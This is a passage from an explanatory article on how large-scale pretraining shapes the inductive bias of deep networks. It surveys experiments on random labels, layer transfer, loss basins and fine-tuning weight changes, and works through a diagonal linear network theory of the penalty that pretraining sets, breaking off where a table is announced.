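# Pretraining as an inductive bias: how large-scale pretraining changed the way deep networks generalise

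## What inductive bias and pretraining are

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to end training at some rules far more often than at others that fit the training data equally well. Pretraining is a long first stage of training on broad data, before any training on a particular task. A language model, for example, may be pretrained to predict the next word of web text. Until the late 2010s, a deep neural network's inductive bias came mostly from its architecture (how its units connect), its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes) and the random starting values of those weights. Since then, much of the bias has come from pretraining, so what a large model does when its task data leave the answer open now depends heavily on its pretraining data.

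### Why data alone cannot settle the rule

Generalisation is a learner's success on inputs that were not in its training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) formalise this in the usual way in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A classifier is a function that gives every possible input a label. Its empirical error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels, and its true risk is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. Training can use only the empirical error, because computing the true risk would require knowing the source.

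A model can easily reach low empirical error and still be useless on new examples. *NN Generalization* (Isola, 2024), a lecture at MIT, describes a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its label. The cabinet makes no mistakes on those examples but cannot label any others.

Many rules can fit the same training data. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) describes a learner that must predict from a toy block's size, colour and shape whether it will be stable on a table. Suppose each feature takes two values: small or large, blue or red, cube or sphere. That makes 2³ = 8 possible blocks. A rule must mark each block as stable or unstable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each new labelled block halves the number of rules that fit the data, so four remain after six blocks.

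Suppose the learner has seen all four cubes, which are stable, and the two red spheres, which roll off, but no blue sphere. The four rules that fit all six examples are "cubes are stable", "cubes and blue blocks are stable", "cubes and small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes and large blue blocks are stable". For either blue sphere, two of these rules predict that it stays and two that it rolls, so a vote among them ends in a tie. More examples of cubes and red spheres would not break the tie.

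With more features, the number of rules that fit the training data becomes enormous. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used seven yes/no features, which give 128 inputs. Labels for 64 of them leave 2⁶⁴ rules that fit perfectly, about 2 × 10¹⁹. A learner that drew one of these rules at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, whereas neural networks trained on the same examples did much better when the true rule was simple.

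To find out why, Mingard and colleagues drew a network's weights at random 100 million times, before any training, and recorded which rule the network computed each time. The probability of a rule fell exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how far a standard algorithm could compress the rule's list of answers. The number of rules also grows exponentially with complexity, and in ordinary networks the two effects roughly cancelled. They then weakened the bias by widening the spread of the random weights. The simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule, but these networks usually learned rules more complicated than the true one and generalised worse, so a bias in the right direction can still be too weak. No bias helps on every problem, and averaged over all possible true rules, the biased networks and the random learner do equally badly.

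### Ruling rules out and merely preferring some

Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. This covers two different mechanisms. A restriction bias removes some rules altogether. If a learner can express only rules about a single feature, "cubes are stable" is the only one that fits the six labelled blocks. A preference bias keeps all four rules but ranks them, perhaps by how few features they mention, which again puts "cubes are stable" first.

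The two learners respond differently when they see a small blue sphere stay put. The restricted learner no longer has a rule that fits, while the other moves down its ranking to "cubes and blue blocks are stable".

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this second kind a soft inductive bias and argues that it is the better design. The standard example of a restriction is the convolutional network for images. It has only a few of the connections of a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and those connections share weights, so the network responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A soft version would keep all the connections and add a penalty for departing from the convolutional pattern.

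Wilson's running example is a polynomial, a sum of terms w_j x^j up to some high power, trained with a penalty of γ^j w_j² on each term. Because γ is greater than 1, higher powers are penalised more heavily. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, although the polynomial could also fit the same points with many other curves. It uses the higher terms when the data are curved. Wilson fitted three problems of varying complexity with a 2nd-order polynomial, an unpenalised 15th-order one and a penalised 15th-order one. The penalised polynomial was as good as or better than the others on every problem and at every amount of data.

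### Networks that fit random labels

According to the traditional explanation of generalisation, a network should generalise if its capacity (roughly, the range of labellings it can fit) is small relative to its training set. Isola explains that having more candidate rules makes it more likely that one will fit the training data by luck, while having more training examples makes this less likely.

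Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether that could be the reason in practice. They replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with one drawn at random, then trained standard networks on the true and the random labels with the same settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance level for ten classes, after training on random ones. Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

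The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, size and optimiser. Capacity depends only on what the network can express, so it was the same in both, but test accuracy differed by 76 points. Capacity therefore cannot explain why the first run generalised. The formal theory has the same problem. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is based on how well a family of rules can fit random labels. It is near its maximum for networks like these, so the limit it gives on test error is too loose to be informative.

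The same experiments include a second comparison that bears more directly on inductive bias. A plain fully connected network with three hidden layers and about 1.74 million weights, nearly the same size as Inception, also fitted the true labels perfectly. It scored 52.39% on the test images, 33 points below Inception. The training data cannot explain that gap, since both networks fitted the same data perfectly.

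How surprising all this should be is a matter of dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the result to show that explanations from architecture alone are too weak, and that useful ones must also draw on things like the geometry of the data or the bias of the training algorithm. Wilson sees little mystery, because the penalised polynomial behaves in the same way: it can fit pure noise, and it still finds the simple curve when there is one. Wilson also points to an old theorem that allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

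R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

where R̂(h) is the error of rule h on n training examples, R(h) is its expected error on new ones, Δ is the range of the error measure, and P(h) is the probability that a prior gave to h before the data came in. The number of rules the learner can express appears nowhere. A rule that fits well and had a high prior probability will generalise, however many bad rules were also available. Bounds of this type can be fairly tight: one that Wilson cites caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

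Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalisation only by a preference for simplicity. Classical theory has theorems that link the simplicity of a whole class of rules to good generalisation. Newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem links this kind of simplicity to good generalisation, so these accounts rely on an undefended assumption. Their objection partly applies to Wilson's bound too. The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours convoluted rules, so it cannot explain why simple rules should suit photographs. Whether a bias helps depends on how well it matches the tasks. The bound also leaves open where the prior comes from, so a human need not design it.

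### Three ways to get a model to do a task

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns to sort reviews from labelled examples. Those examples are its only source of information, even about what the words mean.

Pretraining takes a network with random weights and trains it to predict each next word in a very large body of text. Nobody needs to label the text, because the next word is the correct answer. The result is a base model, a network that continues text. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on the labelled reviews, usually far fewer than training from scratch would need, to adapt its weights to sorting reviews. Companies turn base models into chat assistants by a longer process of the same general kind, called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning (training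 on rewards for good outputs).

The third way is pretraining followed by prompting. The first stage is the same, but there is no second round of training. The user gives the model a prompt, a piece of text that might contain an instruction, a few labelled reviews and one unlabelled review, and the model's continuation supplies the missing label. The weights don't change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. Researchers call learning a task from examples in the prompt "in-context learning". It became widely known with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

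The counting problem applies to all three. Six labelled blocks are consistent with the same four rules whether they appear in a prompt or in a training set. With prompting, though, the optimiser never runs on the task, so whatever determines the answer must already be in the weights or in the wording of the prompt.

Training the same network from random weights and from pretrained weights isolates what pretraining adds. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to sort images into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on text, apart from a new first layer that took in the pixels. The randomly initialised copy reached 99.7% accuracy on the training images and 49.3% on the test images, while the pretrained copy reached 99.8% and 64.7%. Both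 copies could express the same rules and fitted the same data, so their different starting weights led training to different rules. The gain from pretraining varies a good deal, and was 2.4 points with the older GPT-2 on the same task.

Pretraining supplies a soft bias, meaning that it makes some solutions more likely without limiting what the network can fit. When Luo and Shen trained GPT-2 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the pretrained copy fitted 93.9% of the labels and the copy trained from scratch fitted 34.2%. The lower figure probably reflects slow training more than a real limit, since the much smaller networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted such labels completely.

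Pretraining can also give a network a bad inductive bias. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) pretrained image networks on random labels and then fine-tuned them on new images. This helped in some settings because the networks had still learned structure in the images, but it hurt in others because the later layers had become too specialised to the first task.

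### A short history

Pretraining is older than large language models. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, date the start of modern deep learning to 2006, when researchers used pretraining to train networks with many layers, which had been hard to train. They trained one layer at a time without labels, for instance to reconstruct its own input, then trained the next layer on the first one's output, and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled data. The early successes were on images of handwritten digits. In 2010 Erhan and colleagues published a study of why pretraining helped, and in 2011 researchers used layer-by-layer pretraining to win a competition on transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance on another.

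The method faded soon afterwards. In 2012 a convolutional network trained directly on labels, starting from random weights, cut the best error rate on ImageNet from 26.1% to 15.3%. With large labelled datasets, better activation functions and more computing power, the unlabelled first stage no longer seemed worthwhile.

Pretraining continued in another form. Within a year or two, researchers were taking networks already trained on ImageNet's labels, replacing the last layer and fine-tuning the rest on smaller collections such as medical scans, and this became routine in computer vision. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT showed that one network pretrained on unlabelled text could, after brief fine-tuning, do well on many language tasks. Prompting came into wide use after GPT-3. Every leading language model is now first pretrained on a vast body of text.

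*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) gives a theory of how a learner could acquire its bias from data. The learner faces many related tasks from one environment, such as recognising each letter of the alphabet, and looks for features that serve all of them. If it knew the right features in advance, it would need some number of examples, *a*, for each task. If it must also find the features, it needs on the order of *a* + *b*/*n* examples for each of *n* tasks, where *b* measures how complex the possible features are. The *b*/*n* term shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and after enough tasks the learner needs only about *a* examples for a new one.

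That guarantee covers new tasks from the same environment. A language model's pretraining text doesn't come from such a well-defined collection of tasks, and people use the model for work that nobody had in mind when the text was written. What changes when a network's inductive bias is itself learned from data, and which findings about earlier networks still hold?

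## How the starting weights steer later training

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step the optimiser calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The number of steps is limited, and the steps usually shrink as the network fits its data better, so the weights move only a limited distance. When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, training tends to end at one that is easy to reach from the starting weights.

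Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it ends in whichever valley lies below its starting point, even if another valley is just as deep. The starting points that lead into the same valley form its basin of attraction.

Limiting how far the weights can move in training works much like preferring solutions near the starting weights. For example, in a simple linear model whose weights start at zero, stopping training early acts much like adding a penalty on large weights, and for some small models researchers can write down the exact penalty. After pretraining, the distance the weights move is measured from their pretrained values.

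### Two accounts of why this helps

Under the optimisation account, pretraining makes later training easier. Deep networks are hard to train because the lower layers must give useful input to upper layers that are still changing. Pretrained weights might start in a region of the loss surface with lower minima, so that training reaches a lower error on the training data.

Under the regularisation account, pretraining confines later training to solutions that generalise. Regularisation means restricting or penalising some solutions to improve results on new data, often with a looser fit to the training data. If pretraining mainly regularises, training error should therefore stay the same or rise while test error falls, whereas if it mainly helps optimisation, training error should fall.

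Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, put the regularisation account in terms of a prior. Divide the possible weights into basins R₁, R₂ and so on, where basin R_k has volume v_k. A random start lands in R_k with probability r_k, and a pretrained start with probability π_k. For weights θ inside R_k, the two priors are

P_random(θ) = r_k / v_k  and  P_pretrained(θ) = π_k / v_k

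Suppose two basins fit the data equally well and a random start lands in each half the time. If pretraining puts the network in the first basin 99 times out of 100, almost all pretrained networks will end there, because in this idealised picture training never leaves the basin where it starts. Erhan and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since nobody can calculate the probabilities or volumes for a real network.

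### The experiments of 2010

Erhan and colleagues tested two versions of the layer-by-layer pretraining of the time. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input after random noise has corrupted it. In a deep belief network, each layer learns a probabilistic model of its input. They fine-tuned each pretrained network and compared it with a network of the same kind that had started from random weights.

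The networks had one to five hidden layers. Most of the experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The other datasets were Shapeset, which contained tiny images of triangles and squares, and InfiniteMNIST, which provided a practically endless supply of distorted MNIST digits. For each kind of network on MNIST, the researchers chose the best settings using 10 random starts, then trained it again from 400 more. Earlier studies had used only a handful of starts, which left open whether the benefit of pretraining was luck.

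With pretraining, test error fell steadily as networks grew from one hidden layer to four, and it varied about as much between random starts at each depth. Without pretraining, error rose beyond two layers and the number of very bad runs grew sharply. Five-layer networks could not learn from random weights, and even with pretraining they did worse than four-layer ones.

In an experiment by Erhan and colleagues, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the relations between weights rather than their typical sizes. They recorded the distribution of pretrained weights in each layer and drew new random weights from it, which kept the typical sizes but destroyed the relations. Two-layer networks that started from these weights had a test error of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% from ordinary random weights and 1.37% from the real pretrained weights.

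Across 400 runs with pretraining and 400 from random starting weights, the pretrained networks had lower test loss than the randomly started ones at the same training loss. With a single hidden layer, pretraining led to a lower final training loss, as the optimisation account predicts, but with two or three layers it did not. In three-layer networks, pretraining more layers raised the final training error but lowered the test error.

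An earlier experiment had seemed to show that pretraining helps by making optimisation easier. It limited the top layer to 20 units, so that the network could not simply memorise the labels there, and found lower training error with pretraining. But it used early stopping, which is itself a form of regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pretrained networks had higher training error and lower test error.

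In networks with layers of 25 to 800 units, pretraining helped the wide ones and hurt the narrow ones. This is expected of a regulariser, because a small network already has little freedom, and restricting it further can do harm. Pretraining teaches a layer the main ways the images vary, only some of which help to tell digits apart. A narrow layer may have no room left for the useful ones. Ordinary penalties on weight size gave much smaller gains than pretraining.

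They compared the functions that the networks computed during training. At points throughout training, they joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one list, and they plotted these lists in two dimensions for 50 pretrained and 50 randomly initialised networks. The two groups started in different regions and never met. Within each group, the paths stayed together for about seven passes through the data and then separated, apparently towards different valleys in the loss. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller region and became more alike during training, while the others became less alike. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but the pretrained networks' test errors also varied less.

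### A stream of data that never runs out

The results so far favour regularisation as the explanation, but the InfiniteMNIST experiment is harder to reconcile with it. Ordinary networks received 10 million labelled training steps, while pretrained ones received 2.5 million unlabelled steps and 7.5 million labelled ones. The advantage of pretraining did not shrink as the number of examples grew.

An ordinary regulariser should matter less as data grow, because more data rule out more of the bad solutions. In the same experiment, the best penalty on weight size was zero. A network that learns from an endless stream hardly ever sees the same example twice, so a low error on the stream means a low error on new data, and there is no longer a trade-off between fitting and generalising. When Erhan and colleagues went back over the 10 million examples they had used for training, the pretrained network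 had the lower error throughout, which is an optimisation effect.

Their explanation is that early training has a lasting influence. As the weights grow, the network becomes more nonlinear and gradient descent has more trouble crossing from one basin to another, so what the network learns first determines where it stays, and more data cannot undo a poor start. They tested this by replacing one million of the 10 million examples at a time with fresh ones, ten times over, and measuring how much the final network's outputs varied. Replacing the earliest examples changed the outputs more than replacing those in the middle, and pretrained networks varied less. The very last examples also had a large influence, but that was a side effect of keeping the step size constant.

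This evidence is thinner than the rest because the InfiniteMNIST runs used a single random start. The networks were also small by later standards and used an old type of unit that made deep networks hard to train, so some of the optimisation benefit was probably specific to networks of that period. The advantage also doesn't always persist when data is plentiful. In 2018, He and colleagues showed that object detectors trained from random weights could match pretrained ones. Still, the old opposition between the two accounts looks too sharp, since a starting point can affect both which solution training finds and how low the error gets.

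*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) found that the loss landscape was much smoother around weights pretrained on ImageNet than around random weights, so each training step lowered the loss more predictably. The weights also stayed close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning, and closest when the new images resembled those in ImageNet.

### Copying layers from one network to another

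Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested which layers of a trained network help when training on a new task. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two tasks, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each task. They then built new networks for task B by copying the first few layers from the A network and giving the remaining layers random weights. They trained one version on B with the copied layers frozen, and another with every layer free to learn.

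When Yosinski and colleagues froze the copied layers, the first two transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped clearly from the fourth onwards. Part of the drop arose because the higher layers had specialised in task A. The rest arose because units in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another, and training the upper layers alone did not restore the match. To separate the two causes, they ran a control experiment in which they copied layers from the B network into a new network for the same task and froze them. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, although the copied layers had been trained on that task.

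Transfer also worked less well when the tasks were less similar. When one task contained only man-made objects and the other only natural things, copying and freezing seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 points, compared with 8 points for the random split. Even so, features from the distant task were better than random ones.

More surprisingly, when every layer kept learning, networks that began with layers from A did better on B than networks trained on B alone, even after 450,000 further training steps on a large dataset. The gain was 1.6% on average and 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Longer total training was not the reason, because networks that began with B's own layers trained for just as long and gained almost nothing. The gain is modest, but it shows that a network's first task can still affect its performance after a great deal of retraining.

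### Fine-tuned copies in one low-error region

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) asked in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* how much of pretraining's benefit comes from reusing visual features. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 images from each of four collections: photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays. Pretraining helped on all four. On clip art, it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 74.3%.

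Neyshabur and colleagues then cut the images into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Smaller blocks preserve less visual structure but leave the set of pixel values unchanged. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy gain from pretraining shrank with the blocks, so feature reuse accounted for much of it. On the hand drawings, the gain did not shrink this way. Pretrained networks also trained quickly at every block size, whereas networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically as the blocks got smaller. Part of the benefit, especially the speed, therefore came from what they call low-level statistics of the data, which are simpler than recognisable shapes.

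Their best-known experiment tests whether two trained networks lie in the same low-error region. Call the two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, and evaluate the networks along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, for α from 0 to 1

Blending the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one. Blends in different proportions lie on a straight line between the two sets of weights, and if error rises sharply somewhere on that line, there is a barrier between the networks. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both began from identical random weights. They found none between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and some blends were slightly better than either network. There was no barrier even when one network had learned clip art and the other photographs. Fine-tuned pairs also made more of the same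 mistakes and had far more similar internal features than pairs trained from scratch.

Fine-tuned networks can share a basin without staying close to their starting weights, so small weight changes don't fully explain why they share one. Fine-tuning did move the weights relatively little on the photographs and both kinds of drawing, where networks trained from scratch ended three to four times as far from their starting points. On chest X-rays, however, the fine-tuned networks moved about a fifth further than the ones trained from scratch, and there was still no barrier between the fine-tuned networks.

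### How far large language models move

Most of this holds for language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining the weights of several models, calls a shared pretrained start the most important reason that fine-tuned models can be blended without a barrier. But *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured the barrier between pairs of models with different specialities and found that it grew with longer fine-tuning. It remained moderate, below 0.35 in units of loss, even for models trained well past the point of overfitting. These models used LoRA, which allows only a restricted kind of weight change, so the result may not carry over to unrestricted fine-tuning.

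In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. Models with seven or eight billion weights kept almost the same benchmark scores up to a certain amount of noise, then abruptly lost their abilities. The stable region was wider in larger models. It appears mainly when models are scored on whether the final answer is right, since the underlying probabilities change smoothly. In a few directions, a very small step ruined the model. Fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data had much the same effect as random noise, while fine-tuning on dissimilar data moved the weights out of the region sooner. The distance the weights have moved is therefore a poor predictor of lost ability unless the direction is also known.

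In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and tested each altered copy. Many of the changes improved performance on a task in large models, but hardly any did in small ones. A change that helped one task tended to hurt others. For models of up to eight billion weights, picking the best 50 altered copies and having them vote on answers mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although some of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

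This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' report of almost constant scores. Some of the gap may come from differences in benchmarks or in formatting, which can change a model's score without changing what it can do.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights made almost no difference to its predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, small changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, and changing the weights did not improve it. Broad pretraining had put many useful solutions close to the pretrained weights, which suggests why brief fine-tuning can be enough.

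When fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, it changes the later layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the last layer of OLMo2-13B, an open model, changed about twice as much as the early layers. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found a similar pattern in internal representations, which differed little between base and fine-tuned models in the lower half of the network but diverged sharply from about 60% of the way up. Erhan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in small digit-recognition networks, where the first layer hardly changed during fine-tuning and the third changed most.

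Pretrained features largely survive fine-tuning. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that the pattern of active units changed little in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families, and that matching parts of the base and fine-tuned models had similar functions. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B mainly strengthened the directions that were already strongest in its weight matrices. According to *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), representations change considerably more in smaller models.

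### Reinforcement learning and the rounding problem

Reinforcement learning seems to keep models closest to their starting weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

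Much of this depends on how computers store numbers. Models usually hold their weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) showed that reinforcement learning pushes nearly every weight at each step, but about 99% of the changes are so small that they are lost to rounding. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. Counting unchanged weights therefore understates how much training is changing the network.

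Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count of unchanged weights with a test suited to the number format. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, far more than the 0.6% to 18.8% left by ordinary fine-tuning. Five runs from the same model, with different data and training methods, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one typical part of the network, the overlap was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.43 by chance. This agreement is moderate and concerns only which weights changed. *Sparsity Curse* found that separate reinforcement learning runs move the weights in differing directions, while ordinary fine-tuning runs share their main directions.

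To test whether the pretrained weights caused the overlap, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs. The extra overlap disappeared. Two models that give identical answers can therefore change in different places during further training because their weights are arranged differently.

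## A small model in which the effect can be calculated

Nobody can calculate Erhan and colleagues' prior for a real network, but *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a network simple enough for an exact answer. Many solutions fit the new task's data, and the paper's formula uses the pretrained weights to give the one that fine-tuning will reach.

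### The network and its two training stages

A diagonal linear network takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, its input features, and predicts a weighted sum of them:

prediction = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_D x_D

An ordinary linear model stores each coefficient b_j as one number. The diagonal network stores it as a product of two weights, w_j in the first layer and v_j in the second. Both models can compute the same functions, but they learn differently. If gradient descent takes very small steps, b_j in the diagonal network changes at a speed proportional to w_j² + v_j². A coefficient with large weights can therefore change quickly, while one with tiny weights changes slowly at first and speeds up as its weights grow.

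Each feature has two such pairs of weights, and its coefficient is the difference between their products. This lets the coefficient start at zero with nonzero weights.

Anguita and colleagues train the network on one task until it makes no errors on the training examples. They then set all the second-layer weights to a single value and replace each of a feature's two first-layer weights with the sum of the two. This returns the network's predictions to zero, so the effect of pretraining remains only in the sizes of the first-layer weights. Finally, they train both layers on a second task, again until there are no training errors. Resetting the second layer resembles replacing an image network's last layer before fine-tuning.

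Three settings describe the starting weights. If w and v are a feature's first-layer and second-layer weights before pretraining, the absolute scale is c = w² + v². The relative scale is λ = (w² − v²)/c, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the second-layer weight is larger in magnitude. The reset scale γ is the size of the second-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning.

### Fixed features and learned features

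The size of the starting weights matters even without pretraining. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues trained this kind of network on a single task in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). In the fixed-feature or "lazy" regime, the starting weights are so large that small relative changes are enough to fit the data, so the network keeps its initial features and only recombines them. In the feature-learning or "rich" regime, the starting weights are so small that they must grow a lot, and those of the useful features grow fastest. The distinction also applies to networks with many hidden units. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), groups of units in the feature-learning regime specialise in different features of the data.

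Woodworth and colleagues showed that large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, Σ b_j², and tiny ones to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ |b_j|. Minimising absolute values tends to give a sparse solution, which uses few features, while minimising squares spreads the coefficients over many. If only r out of d features matter, the sparse solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well, whereas the spread-out one needs on the order of d. The sparse limit is hard to reach in practice because the starting weights must be exponentially small.

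### The penalty that pretraining sets

Anguita and colleagues extended this result to two training stages. They built on *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), which had shown that the balance between the layers matters as well as the overall scale. Their theorem states that fine-tuning ends at the coefficients that minimise

Q(b) = q(b₁; t₁) + q(b₂; t₂) + … + q(b_D; t_D)

among all those that fit every fine-tuning example. It assumes infinitely small training steps and zero training error. Q is a penalty that nobody wrote into the training procedure, and a low penalty works much like a high prior probability. The penalty on one feature is

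q(b; t) = (t/4) · [1 − √(1 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z)], where z = 2b/t

The threshold t differs between features. When a coefficient b is much smaller in size than t, the penalty is close to b²/(2t), so it is smaller for features with a higher threshold. When |b| is well above t, the penalty is roughly proportional to |b| and depends only weakly on t.

Pretraining enters through the threshold alone. If p_j is the coefficient that feature j had at the end of pretraining, then with γ = 0

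t_j = 2c(1 + λ) · [1 + √(1 + (p_j/c)²)]

and a positive γ raises every threshold by the same amount. A larger pretrained coefficient means a higher threshold, so the feature is cheaper to use in the new task. This fits the way the network trains, since a large p_j leaves behind large first-layer weights and those let b_j move quickly.

At extreme settings the formula approaches one of three simpler penalties.

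The absolute-value penalty, Σ |b_j|, arises when λ is close to −1 and γ is close to zero. Most of the learning in pretraining then happens in the second layer, and resetting that layer removes what it learned. The network is biased toward sparse solutions and is no more likely to use a pretrained feature than any other.

When c is close to zero and λ is close to 1, the network's penalty approaches the reuse penalty, Σ b_j²/|p_j|. A coefficient of 0.3 adds 0.1 to this penalty if the feature's pretrained coefficient was 0.9, but 0.9 if it was 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore favours features that had large coefficients in pretraining.

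When c or γ is very large, the penalty becomes the plain-squares penalty, Σ b_j², because the starting weights are much larger than whatever pretraining added and all thresholds are nearly equal. Pretrained features then give no advantage, and the network has no bias toward sparse solutions.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the network has two features, with pretrained coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. The new task has a single training example, in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 1. Any solution with b₁ + b₂ = 1 fits it.

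Under the reuse penalty, fine-tuning minimises b₁²/0.9 + b₂²/0.1. The minimum is at (0.9, 0.1), where the penalty is 1, compared with about 2.8 for an even split. Under plain squares, the even split (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest penalty, at 0.5 compared with 0.82 for (0.9, 0.1). On a test input in which the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the network with the reuse penalty predicts 0.9 and the one with plain squares predicts 0.5, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Whether the pretrained coefficients affect the answer depends on the scale of the weights before pretraining and at the reset.

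Intermediate settings give predictions between these extremes. For this training example, the theorem's formula makes the two coefficients proportional to their thresholds. With γ = 0, the prediction on the test input is 0.89 when the absolute scale c is 0.01, 0.81 when c = 0.1 and 0.54 when c = 1.

The absolute-value penalty does not favour any one solution here, because it equals 1 for every pair of positive coefficients that fits the training example. If the second feature instead equals 2 in that example, the coefficients must satisfy b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, and the absolute-value penalty is smallest at (0, 0.5). This solution uses only the second feature, which was weak in pretraining. The reuse penalty gives about (0.69, 0.15), and the plain squared penalty gives (0.2, 0.4).

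### Why the network cannot have the best of both

The most useful bias would often combine reuse and sparsity, because a new task might need only a few of the many features that a network learned in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues use two measures to examine how far one penalty can provide both reuse and sparsity.

The sparsity order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty rises when its fine-tuned coefficient grows by 1%. It is 1 for an absolute-value penalty and 2 for a squared penalty, and the closer it is to 1, the stronger the network's bias towards sparse solutions. Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%. It is −1 for the reuse penalty and 0 for a penalty that does not depend on pretraining.

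Anguita and colleagues proved that the sparsity order and the pretraining dependence always add up to between 1 and 2. The ideal combination, an order of 1 and a dependence of −1, adds up to 0 and is therefore impossible. Full dependence on pretraining requires an order of 2, and a fully sparse bias does not depend on pretraining at all.

The shape of the penalty curve explains why a strong bias toward sparse solutions comes with a weak dependence on pretraining. Pretraining affects the penalty only through the threshold. The threshold matters most for coefficients well below it, where the penalty grows with the square of the coefficient. For coefficients far above it, the penalty favours sparse solutions but hardly depends on the threshold. A network can also operate between these extremes, with some bias toward sparsity and some dependence on pretraining, and the relative scale λ controls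 where.

The table applies the formula to the example that requires b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, with c close to zero and γ = 0. It gives both measures for a coefficient whose fine-tuned value equals its pretrained value.

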